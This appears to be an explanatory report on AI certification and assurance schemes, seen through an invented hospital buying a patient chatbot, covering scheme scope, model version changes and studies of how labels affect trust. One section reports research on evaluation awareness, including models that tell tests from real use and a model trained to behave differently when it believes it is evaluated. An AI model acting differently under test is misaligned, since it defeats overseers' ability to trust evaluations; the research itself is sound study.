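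A scheme owner gains when more companies adopt its scheme, so it has a reason to keep the requirements easy. Every certificate is also a possible insurance sale. A tester that fails an agent may lose a customer, and the auditors depend on AIUC for approval and on vendors for repeat business. Zeltser thinks that promises of "fast and easy" audits, which have hurt the credibility of SOC reports, could have the same effect here. He compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

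AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives the company a reason not to certify bad agents, because it would bear the losses on any it insured. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in AIUC, Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani describe earlier insurers that promoted safety. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia drew up building rules and sent inspectors to enforce them. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, and developed crash tests for cars. Dattani argues that an insurer wants to avoid requirements that are too strict, because nobody would buy the policies, or too lax, because the insurer pays for the failures.

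This is a good general argument, and critics of other schemes make a version of it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers of the most advanced models choose their own auditors. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. But the argument depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies and sets the prices, while a licensed insurer (the reports name Beazley as one partner) issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may shrink when claims are high. If that is correct, bad certificates would cost AIUC some income and perhaps a business partner, but others would bear most of each loss.

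Two further limits would apply even if AIUC bore every loss itself. First, insurance is a separate purchase, so if a certified agent without a policy fails badly, AIUC faces no claim. Aldermoor cannot tell from Pennick's badge whether Pennick has bought the insurance. Second, the certificate and the insurance price can depend on the same tests. AIUC's founders say that insurers lack data on past losses from AI and can use the results of tests on agents instead. If the tests miss a kind of failure, the certificate and the price will both be wrong, and nobody will find out until claims arrive. AIUC warns in its submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

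The founders' reply weakens the comparison with rating agencies but does not refute it. Figures on how many agents fail the tests, and on claims involving certified agents, would do more to settle the question than any argument about incentives. Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. That seems fair, because the tests target failures that an audit of management can easily miss.

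Sensiba calls itself "provisionally accredited" for AIUC-1, but that approval comes from AIUC, not a national accreditation body. On its AIUC-1 audit page, BSI lists its accreditation by three national bodies among the reasons to choose BSI. That accreditation is relevant to BSI's general competence, but it covers a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

### BSI's three assessments

BSI has also begun to offer its own assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI announced three on 14 October 2026. They assess different things and result in different documents.

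The BSI assessment most relevant to Aldermoor's problem covers applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots. BSI tests the finished application rather than only the underlying model, so the results reflect the vendor's data, instructions, search software and filters. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant to the question, whether the language is abusive, and how good the application's summaries are. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. Biometric Update mentions neither a pass mark nor a certificate, so in ISO's terms the outcome looks like a test report. The hospital would learn more about the answers its patients would get if Pennick commissioned the assessment with Aldermoor's own leaflets loaded than if it used a demonstration version.

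The second assessment looks at how a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, model or module. BSI aims it at products that do not legally require an outside assessment. It draws on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and on ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk. A company that passes receives a technical report, the BSI Mark of Trust and a certificate that refers to both documents. The two documents give guidance without pass-or-fail requirements, so BSI has to set its own criteria for passing, and a buyer would need to see those criteria to know what the certificate requires.

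The assessment of how a company handles its chatbot's risks leads to a certificate and a logo, while the one that measures the chatbot's answers leads to a report. Vendors are likely to display the logo. A hospital that sees the Mark of Trust on Pennick's chatbot should not assume that BSI has checked the medical answers. It should ask for the technical report, which may describe the risks Pennick identified and how the company dealt with them.

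The third, a pilot, covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk: those that identify people at a distance, some that categorise people by their physical features, and those that recognise emotions. The category excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so it would not cover a face check when a patient logs in to Pennick's chatbot. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and the datasets. It follows the Act's procedure for such reviews, and a positive result is meant to produce a Union technical documentation assessment certificate and an attestation on the quality management system.

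BSI cannot yet give these documents legal effect, because only a notified body can issue the certificate the Act requires. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority in the EU has designated to do so. BSI is working towards designation. Until it succeeds, its service helps providers prepare for the legal assessment but does not replace it. The same applies to its competitor DEKRA, which has not announced designation either, although the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited it to assess the same three kinds of system.

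The EU has postponed these high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a vendor could mislead buyers by advertising a completed pilot as approval under the Act. A buyer can check by asking for the name of the notified body and the date of its designation.

BSI writes the rules for its risk management assessment, carries it out and issues the result, so it combines three of the roles that critics fault AIUC for combining. This is common in voluntary certification, and BSI does not sell insurance for the products it assesses. But it has a commercial interest in selling a vendor several assessments. Its managing director for AI, Omkar Joshi, presents the new schemes as assurance for the whole "AI stack", though a vendor may have bought only one of them.

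### Singapore's programme for testing firms

The value of Pennick's third badge, "Independently safety tested", depends on how good the laboratory is. Singapore has designed a programme to address this by approving firms that test AI systems, though not the systems themselves. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the minister Josephine Teo announced on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is responsible for it.

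An applicant has to show that it can do the testing, measured against guidelines such as the starter kit for testing language-model applications that IMDA published in January 2026. The kit sets out five main risks, the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results. The foundation also checks that the firm is in good standing, financially sustainable and ready to operate. It charges no fees for application or accreditation, so it has no fee income to gain from approving firms too readily. However, it also wants to build up a supply of testers, and very strict criteria would keep that supply small.

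The foundation planned to launch the programme by the third quarter of 2026. That date has passed, but the launch remains unconfirmed. By May, seven firms had expressed early interest, including Ernst & Young, PwC and the testing company Resaro, but this does not mean the foundation has approved them. If a laboratory tells Aldermoor that it holds this accreditation, the hospital should ask the foundation to confirm it.

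Alex Leung, co-founder of Vulcan, one of the interested firms, told The Straits Times that many testers simply run public sets of questions or stock jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to make a system break its own safety rules. In his view, proper testing has to fit the application, its connected tools, its data and the threats it faces. Buyers might want such a programme because accreditation can show that a firm knows how to test in this way. But it cannot show that the firm did so for Pennick, since a vendor can ask an accredited tester for a small and undemanding job. Aldermoor would still need the test report, and the accreditation would only give it a reason to take the report seriously.

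### IEEE, LNE and the Cloud Security Alliance

Three other schemes certify different things. One is CertifAIEd, which is run by IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, and deals with the ethics of AI systems. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE uses the name for certifying both products and professionals, so a vendor that advertises CertifAIEd may mean that assessors have examined its product or that an employee holds the qualification. For Aldermoor, an employee's qualification would be evidence only of that person's training. A product certificate would concern the ethical criteria and would not show whether the product's advice about tablets is medically correct.

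France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes a company uses to design, develop and evaluate AI systems and to maintain them in use. This certificate is closer to the technical work than one for a management system, because the auditor can ask how the developers chose the test data and whether any of it was also used in training. But it covers only the method, so a chatbot built by a certified method may still perform poorly.

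In the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme, cloud companies describe their security practices in a public registry. STAR for AI extends the programme to AI and is based on the alliance's own catalogue of AI controls. At the first level, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire, which is a declaration in ISO's terms. The second level builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it involves outside auditors.

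Unlike the customer portals where most vendors keep their certificates, the public registry lets a hospital read an entry before it signs anything. But entries can contain different kinds of evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance also lets companies add an AIUC-1 certification to their listing, so one vendor's entry might consist of its own answers, another's of a management certificate, and a third's of a certificate for a single agent. A buyer who knows only that a vendor is "listed in the STAR Registry" cannot tell which of these to expect.

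### The schemes side by side

The table uses the five life-cycle stages, from design and data to operation and change. If a scheme's stages or period vary by assessment, the buyer has to find them in the certificate or report.

| Scheme | Object | Stages covered | Evidence used | Validity | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Those within the scope the company draws | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Three years, with yearly surveillance | National accreditation bodies, if the certification body seeks accreditation |
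| AIUC-1 | One AI agent in a configuration the vendor chooses | Evaluation, deployment, operation and change | Audit of controls; attacks on the agent and other tests | Twelve months, with tests at least every three months | AIUC |
| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | A high-risk biometric system and its provider's quality management system | Mainly the stages before sale | Technical documentation; datasets and model capabilities where applicable | No legal certificate until BSI is a notified body | A national authority in the EU, which has yet to designate BSI |
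| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | Evaluation | Test results | The version tested | BSI runs it itself |
| BSI risk management assessment | The management of one product's risks | Those the assessment names | Assessment against BSI's criteria, based on two guidance documents | See the certificate | BSI runs it itself |
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | A testing firm | None directly; the firms work mostly at evaluation | Technical competence, standing, finances, readiness | To be confirmed with the foundation | The AI Verify Foundation approves the firms |
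| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product, or a person | Those the assessment names | Assessment against ethical criteria; for people, their qualification | See the certificate | IEEE |
| LNE process certification | The processes for building and maintaining AI | Design and data, training, evaluation, operation and change | Audit of the processes | See the certificate | LNE audits the processes itself |
| STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | Those its answers or certificate cover | The company's own answers; at the second level, also an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | See the registry entry | Nobody at the first level; at the second, as for ISO/IEC 42001 |

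## What does approval at one stage say about the rest of an AI system's life?

Approval at one stage is evidence about that stage, for the version and conditions the assessors saw. A buyer who relies on it for later stages is adding assumptions, and the certificate does not show whether they hold. Take Pennick's third badge, "Independently safety tested". The laboratory tested the chatbot at the evaluation stage, before release, and Aldermoor's patients may be using it a year later. To get from the badge to a safe chatbot, the buyer has to reason roughly like this:

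1. The chatbot passed the laboratory's tests.
2. Nothing relevant about it has changed since.
3. The hospital will use it under conditions like those of the tests.
4. It behaves with patients as it behaved with the testers.
5. Therefore it is safe for the hospital's patients.

This argument would be sensible for an electric kettle, because the kettle in the shop is a copy of the one the laboratory tested, kitchens are much alike, and a kettle cannot detect that it is being tested. For a chatbot, all four of the argument's assumptions are open to doubt, though not equally.

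A pass can itself be unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes problems that outside assessors can find when they repeat a developer's tests. The original testers may have made mistakes in running the procedure or used a scoring method with a hidden bias, or the model's answers may shift with small changes in wording that nobody had tried. Reviewers may also conclude that a test measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology when the question is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Pennick's 94 per cent on medical questions may have a milder form of this weakness, because exam questions about medicines differ from what a worried patient types the night before surgery.

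### Nine versions in one year

Even a sound result describes only one version of a system, and it is hard to dismiss a later change as too small to matter. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a proposal for audits inside AI companies, that a machine-learning model mixes its data sources together, so engineers cannot be sure that improving one behaviour will leave the others unchanged. An earlier paper they cite calls this "Change Anything Change Everything".

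The numbers in this example are invented. Pennick's certificate lasts 365 days, and outside testers examine the chatbot on days 0, 91, 182 and 273, about as often as AIUC-1 requires. Pennick replaces the underlying model every 42 days.

| Version | Days in service | Outside test | Days in use before any outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–41 | Day 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 42–83 | None | 42 |
| 3 | 84–125 | Day 91 | 7 |
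| 4 | 126–167 | None | 42 |
| 5 | 168–209 | Day 182 | 14 |
| 6 | 210–251 | None | 42 |
| 7 | 252–293 | Day 273 | 21 |
| 8 | 294–335 | None | 42 |
| 9 | 336–364 | None | 29 |

The testers see four of the nine versions. The other five are in service for 197 days, or 54 per cent of the year. The four tested versions can also be in use for weeks before the testers reach them. Counting those days, on 239 days of the year, or about 65 per cent, patients are talking to a version that no outsider has yet tested.

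Timing matters as well as frequency. If Pennick replaced the model every 91 days, on the morning of each test, the testers would see every version at the start of its service. If it replaced the model the day after each test, they would see each version on its last day. Pennick would pay for the same number of tests and show the same badge either way.

The untested versions aren't necessarily worse, since suppliers usually replace a model because the new one is better at most things. But for those 197 days the hospital depends on Pennick's own testing.

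AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, the two schemes that Pennick advertises by name, do not require outside testers to return as soon as the model changes. Under AIUC-1, the vendor itself must test the change, and the outside testers can wait for the next quarterly round. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company repeats its own assessments when the product changes, and the auditors look at a sample of changes on their yearly visit. Once the product changes, a laboratory report such as BSI's performance assessment no longer describes the version in use. For BSI's Mark of Trust, LNE's process certificate and IEEE's CertifAIEd, the buyer has to ask what the scheme rules require.

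The world can also change while the software stays the same. If the hospital's pharmacists revise their advice on blood thinners in March, a chatbot last updated in January is out of date.

### The hospital's patients and the laboratory's prompts

A test is run under fixed conditions, including the prompts, the documents attached to the system and the filters switched on. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council position paper in favour of certification, argues that current evaluation mostly examines a model's outputs in a controlled setting and leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose, with what oversight, and which people it affects.

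Raji and colleagues point out that medical device rules have long taken account of intended use. A flat wooden stick is a medical device, in the lowest risk class, if its maker intends it for holding down a patient's tongue, but not if it is meant for an ice lolly. The risk of image-recognition software likewise depends on whether it looks for cats or tumours. Raji and colleagues' worked example is an invented photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its developers rely on a real dataset of celebrity photographs in which about 78 per cent of the people are 45 or younger. The detector could do well on those photographs but badly with older customers, or with people whose culture expects a straight face in a portrait.

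Aldermoor's patients differ from a laboratory's testers in similar ways. Some will misspell the name of their medicine, write in a second language, or leave out a fact that the right answer depends on. The laboratory may have tested messages like these, but the badge does not show whether it did. The hospital can do more about this gap than about most others. It can pay for a trial with its own leaflets and a few hundred real questions, and even a simple trial can catch the worst mismatches.

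### Models that can tell a test from real use

One way to measure how far tests differ from ordinary use is to question AI models about records of both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the training programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, uses 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed records to 12 models and asked up to five closed questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. For each model, they chose the questions that worked best on a calibration sample. A record's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

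The researchers then used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the older models tested from the same company, and the AUROC of Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across three releases. This also matters for the hospital's conditions, because no model could separate the two groups if the tests looked just like real use.

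Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the measurement. About 11 per cent of the variation in scores came from which model had written the replies in the real-use records. Every judging model tended to rate exchanges written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, so some apparent test detection may be a reaction to writing style. The published range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include their correction for this. Asking the question may also prime the model to look for tests. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, and they did not study whether models act on what they notice.

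Evidence that models act on the belief that they are being tested is mixed. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some staged situations designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on their answers. The paper also cites findings that models that mention the test often behave more safely, though this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

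Checking a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will not settle whether it is reacting to the test, because it can react without mentioning it. Researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to computer code only when it believed it was being evaluated, then found cases in which it added the annotation but wrote nothing about a test. In the environments used for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, visible remarks about being tested were extremely rare, and the researchers regard their count as a lower bound. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

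A test can overstate or understate how safe a model is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action harms nobody.

For Pennick's chatbot, this is probably the least pressing of the four doubts. The experiments mostly concern whether a model misbehaves, and a chatbot that gives wrong advice about a tablet is more likely to lack the right leaflet than to have behaved differently during testing. The doubt matters more if the chatbot can change bookings or read records. OpenAI researchers have proposed a partial precaution, which is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write it. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style was still noticeable after they had replaced up to nine messages. Even so, a hospital that reuses its patients' real questions, with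 permission, will get tests much closer to ordinary use than a standard set of prompts would provide.

### Audit tools and the whole life cycle

If approval at one stage is such weak evidence about the others, an obvious remedy is to check every stage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the means to do this are still missing. They cite a 2020 finding by Raji and colleagues that auditing tools tend to cover separate stages and not the whole life cycle, and add that this gap "has not closed".

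That is a generous reading of the 2020 paper, which contains no survey of tools. Raji and colleagues observed that outside audits tend to happen after release, when a system may already have harmed people, and that outside auditors usually see only its outputs and not the training data or earlier versions. Their answer was an internal audit in five steps that runs alongside development:

- **Scoping.** Auditors review the intended use and its possible social effects.
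- **Mapping.** They record who is building the system and begin a list of ways it could fail.
- **Collecting documents.** They check that descriptions of the data and the model exist.
- **Testing.** They attack the system and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs, or advise against release.

Internal auditors have access that outsiders lack, but they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and present internal audits as a complement to outside checks.

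*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) provides stronger evidence on the tools. It draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations and classifies 390 tools (435 in the later version, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues). Nearly half of the 390 help auditors choose or manage standards, and about three in ten measure performance. Only two help auditors communicate results, and about a dozen help them press for changes afterwards. The practitioners also described obstacles that software would not remove. One auditor complained that access usually goes to people willing to "say nice things". Companies often withheld or only partly disclosed details such as which version of a model was running, which a buyer needs to know to judge whether a test still applies.

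These findings support the complaint about the life cycle only indirectly. Ojewale and colleagues sorted tools by the stages of an audit, from discovering harms to advocacy, not the stages of an AI system's life. Their interviewees were from North America and Europe, and the researchers found most of them through their own contacts. The study does show that anyone auditing a system from start to finish has to assemble or build many of the tools, and that the available tools support measuring a system far better than acting on the results.

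### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose to certify what happens to people once a system is in use. If a chatbot's output tells a patient to stop a tablet two days before an operation, the outcome is whether the patient understood, stopped the tablet and had the operation on time. The researchers want evidence of benefit as well as evidence that nothing went wrong, because a harmless system may still not help anyone.

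One paper scored ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and CertifAIEd, and concluded that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for covering the life cycle and "none" for impact. The scores are judgements based on documents, and the paper's purpose is to argue for a new kind of certificate, but the result for ISO/IEC 42001 matches what the standard requires.

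The scheme they sketch would produce results that can be compared between systems, assess systems in use throughout their lives, and measure benefit as well as risk. Its assessors would have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and it would give buyers and investors a signal simple enough to act on. The signal is modeled on LEED, the American rating for green buildings, which has four levels and lets a building make up for a weak score in one area with a strong one in another. An AI system could enter at a low tier on evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as test results and incident records, and move up as evidence of good outcomes accumulated.

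Critics could say that companies cannot yet measure such outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that the leading developers already hold most of the evidence and need only standardise it and let outsiders verify it. This reply works for the lowest tier, but the evidence they list is largely tests, logs and governance documents, the kind they criticise elsewhere for missing outcomes. The new part of the proposal would need new measurement. They answer the objection that laws would do the job with more authority by arguing that law is slow and sets a minimum, while certification can reward vendors who go further. They concede that the label will change little if buyers choose on price or convenience, so they want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take it into account.

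An outcome certificate has a large advantage over a laboratory badge because it is based on observing patients use the chatbot. Nobody has to assume that test conditions match real ones or that the chatbot behaves the same way under test. But the result is hard to attribute, because if fewer operations are cancelled after Aldermoor installs the chatbot, the reason might be the chatbot, a new telephone line staffed by nurses, or a quiet winter. The evidence would also come only from Aldermoor, so another hospital would have to check whether its conditions are similar. And if Pennick replaces the model every 42 days, a six-month study spans at least five versions, so its result describes a mixture of them. Outcome certificates therefore seem better suited to products that change slowly, or to yearly checks on a vendor whose newer versions somebody is also testing.

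### Auditing the whole company

In another 2026 proposal, a group of researchers set out four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general models. Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Audits at the upper levels aim to judge the risks of the whole organisation, including its security, computing hardware, decision-making and the models that only its own staff use.

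The researchers argue that a favourable finding about one part can mislead even when it is true. A company may submit its safest public product while running a riskier model internally. Its engineers may relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined, and a company may protect its public service well but its model files poorly.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
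|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | One system in several versions, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, intentional concealment, differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems with safeguards removed, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff | Problems in anything they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
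| 3, high | Several years, continuously | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception elaborate enough to corrupt the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Tamper-evident records, sites at short notice, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of, compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |

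The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. They want level 1 to be the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors have already piloted level 1, but level 3 currently looks very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

Only the upper levels give the promised view of the company. A level 1 audit examines one system over a few weeks, and the researchers themselves say its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company as a whole. A buyer who saw "AI Assurance Level 1" on a web page could easily draw the same wrong inference that Pennick's laboratory badge invites.

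There is still a strong case for looking inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at outside organisations that happened during evaluations of their models. It is unknown whether any certificate covered those evaluations, and a certificate for the public product would have had little bearing on the break-ins.

The researchers' most useful suggestion for ordinary buyers is to time each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors could review governance once or twice a year, examine a new model when the company releases it, and leave fast-changing behaviour to continuous automatic monitoring. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it when one of them changed. In the invented example, this would prevent the 197 days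 when Pennick's badge stayed up over untested versions. The researchers say there is no consensus on which changes are large enough to count.

For Aldermoor, a high-level audit of the company that trained Pennick's model would cover a part of the system that neither the hospital nor Pennick can inspect, but not Pennick's own instructions, filters and leaflets. Most firms that sell chatbots to hospitals could not afford an audit at these prices.

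### What narrow checks do well

A narrow check can still be a good one. A laboratory that only attacks chatbots will probably find more weaknesses in two weeks than a general auditor who must cover data, training, testing, deployment and management in the same time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing assessors by subject, such as a cybersecurity specialist for hacking risks and a biologist for biological ones, and bringing them in when their tests will be most informative. It also describes developers getting fuller coverage by combining assessors who repeat the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum speaks for companies that choose their own assessors, so its preference for flexible arrangements is unsurprising. But the proposal for four assurance levels, which calls for much more intrusive audits, also relies on specialist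 subcontractors, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit.

Partial labels can be combined in the same way if each one states its scope accurately. Suppose Pennick widens its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to include the chatbot. The certificate is then evidence that Pennick has a procedure for handling changes. The laboratory's report gives results for one version, AIUC-1's quarterly tests cover later versions, and a trial at the hospital covers the leaflets and the patients. Each document supports a different assumption in the buyer's argument, and together they make a much better case than any one alone.

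The combination fails if its parts describe different things. The laboratory may have tested version 1 without the booking system and AIUC's testers may have tested version 3 with it, while the hospital is buying version 4. Even near-identical versions need care, because the Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests may have to use a near-identical version. It also reports that different assessors' results are hard to compare because of the lack of technical standards for testing advanced models. Two labels can also cover the same stage and leave another uncovered. For example, three laboratory reports on the same release would contain nothing about April.

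Frontier audits would have a lead auditor to notice such gaps, but in Aldermoor's tender nobody has that job unless the hospital takes it on. The hospital's buyer can list the version, date and configuration given in each document, and ask Pennick about any entry that does not match the chatbot on offer.

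## Do buyers read more into labels than the labels certify?

Buyers probably do read more into labels than the labels certify, but no published study appears to have tested single-stage AI labels on real buyers. Researchers have mostly shown members of the public an invented AI product, with or without a label, and asked how much they trust it. These experiments support the claim that a label raises trust, but they provide only weak evidence that the extra trust extends to qualities nobody checked, and they do not measure purchases.

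If a competent laboratory has tested Pennick's chatbot, Aldermoor has a reason to trust it somewhat more. But if the laboratory tested only for abusive language, the hospital reads too much into the "Independently safety tested" badge when it also becomes more confident that the chatbot's advice about tablets is correct.

### Labels and trust

The earliest of these studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one everyday use (music, route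 planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same two uses again, supposing that the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the everyday ones.

Everyone in the survey saw the label, so there was no control group. Part of the nine-point rise may have come from respondents guessing which answer the researchers expected, since they answered the same question before and after reading about the label.

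de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem by deciding at random who saw a label. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. Most of the scenarios involved MyJob, an invented system that decides whether an applicant gets an interview. Participants rated two kinds of trust on a seven-point scale: trust in the system's competence, and trust in its goodwill and integrity. The third experiment used the best sample, recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. One group rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one, while the other group rated two unlabelled systems.

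| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system, labelled | First system, unlabelled | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised the first system's ratings by 0.6 to 0.9 of a point. The second experiment found an increase of about two points in competence, but its participants were volunteers found through social media, so the smaller figure is the better guide. Even that may be too high for readers of Pennick's brochure, which has only the badge. Participants also read that a label means a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and that a panel of experts had verified this one, and they had no reason to doubt either statement.

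By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This may explain part of the disagreement with de Almeida and colleagues, who told their participants that the issuer was a foundation specialised in assessing AI. A buyer who has never heard of the laboratory on Pennick's badge may ignore the badge.

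Interviews produced similar findings on who should issue labels. For a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. According to *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers, and few people in either group wanted private companies. Lay users saw a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts were more sceptical, and their trust depended on how robust the certification process was. The summary is second-hand and aimed at selling consultancy, so its details deserve some caution, but the split between experts and lay users is plausible.

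Most of these labels were simply present or absent. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a three-level traffic-light label with 100 participants in Germany and Austria, who rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the level on the label. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow light, although participants saw labelled and unlabelled products mixed together. People seem to assume that an unlabelled product is moderately trustworthy, which could be too generous or too harsh.

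Pfeuffer told participants that the light summed up how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Because the study concerned perception, Pfeuffer deliberately assigned the levels to products at random rather than by a formula. The ratings therefore changed by a large amount in response to a coloured circle that carried no information about the product.

### Confidence in things nobody checked

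None of these experiments was designed to detect over-reading. Detecting it would require asking participants separately about qualities the assessors examined and qualities they did not, then checking whether the label raised ratings of both. Some of the results are still relevant.

The clearest evidence comes from the 12 interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held before their survey. They compared interviewees' understanding of each heading on the Digital Trust Label with the label's own definition. Eleven interviewees had roughly the right idea of security, nine of data protection and eight of reliability, but only two of "fair user interaction". The label defines this as covering automated decisions, equal treatment of users and the absence of price discrimination based on their data. Twelve people are too few to support a percentage, but the phrase is probably at fault, since ten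 of them misunderstood it.

"Reliability" is a more worrying case for a hospital. On this label, it includes steps to keep the service running without interruption, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the answers are right. Trust in AI for high-stakes uses that included medical diagnosis rose after people learned of a label with no criterion for accurate diagnoses. They may have read too much into the label, or they may have sensibly assumed that a company that protects data well is probably careful in other ways.

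Some interviewees, however, noticed the gap without prompting. One wanted a criterion showing that the AI had been right 99 per cent of the time rather than 80, and some feared that a label without accuracy figures would lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. So a fair number of people can see what a label leaves out, at least when a researcher shows them its headings and gives them time to think.

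In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, one of the goodwill questions was whether "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no panel of experts could verify about a piece of software. The researchers expected the label to raise competence ratings clearly more than goodwill ratings, but it did so only in the second of the three experiments. In the other two, it raised both by about the same amount. The goodwill score averages six questions, including some about integrity, which an audit could reasonably bear on, so this is only a hint that people read too much into the label.

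The second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues comes close to varying a label's scope. Some participants saw a plain label, and others saw one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in competence by a further 0.55 of a point and trust in goodwill by 0.41. The researchers conclude that comprehensive labels work better, against earlier advice to keep them simple. But their longer label only listed more virtues and did not say what the assessors had left out. The system was also fictional, with no real qualities to judge, so the experiment could not show whether readers understood it better. A vendor could draw the unwelcome lesson that adding reassuring words to a badge is worthwhile.

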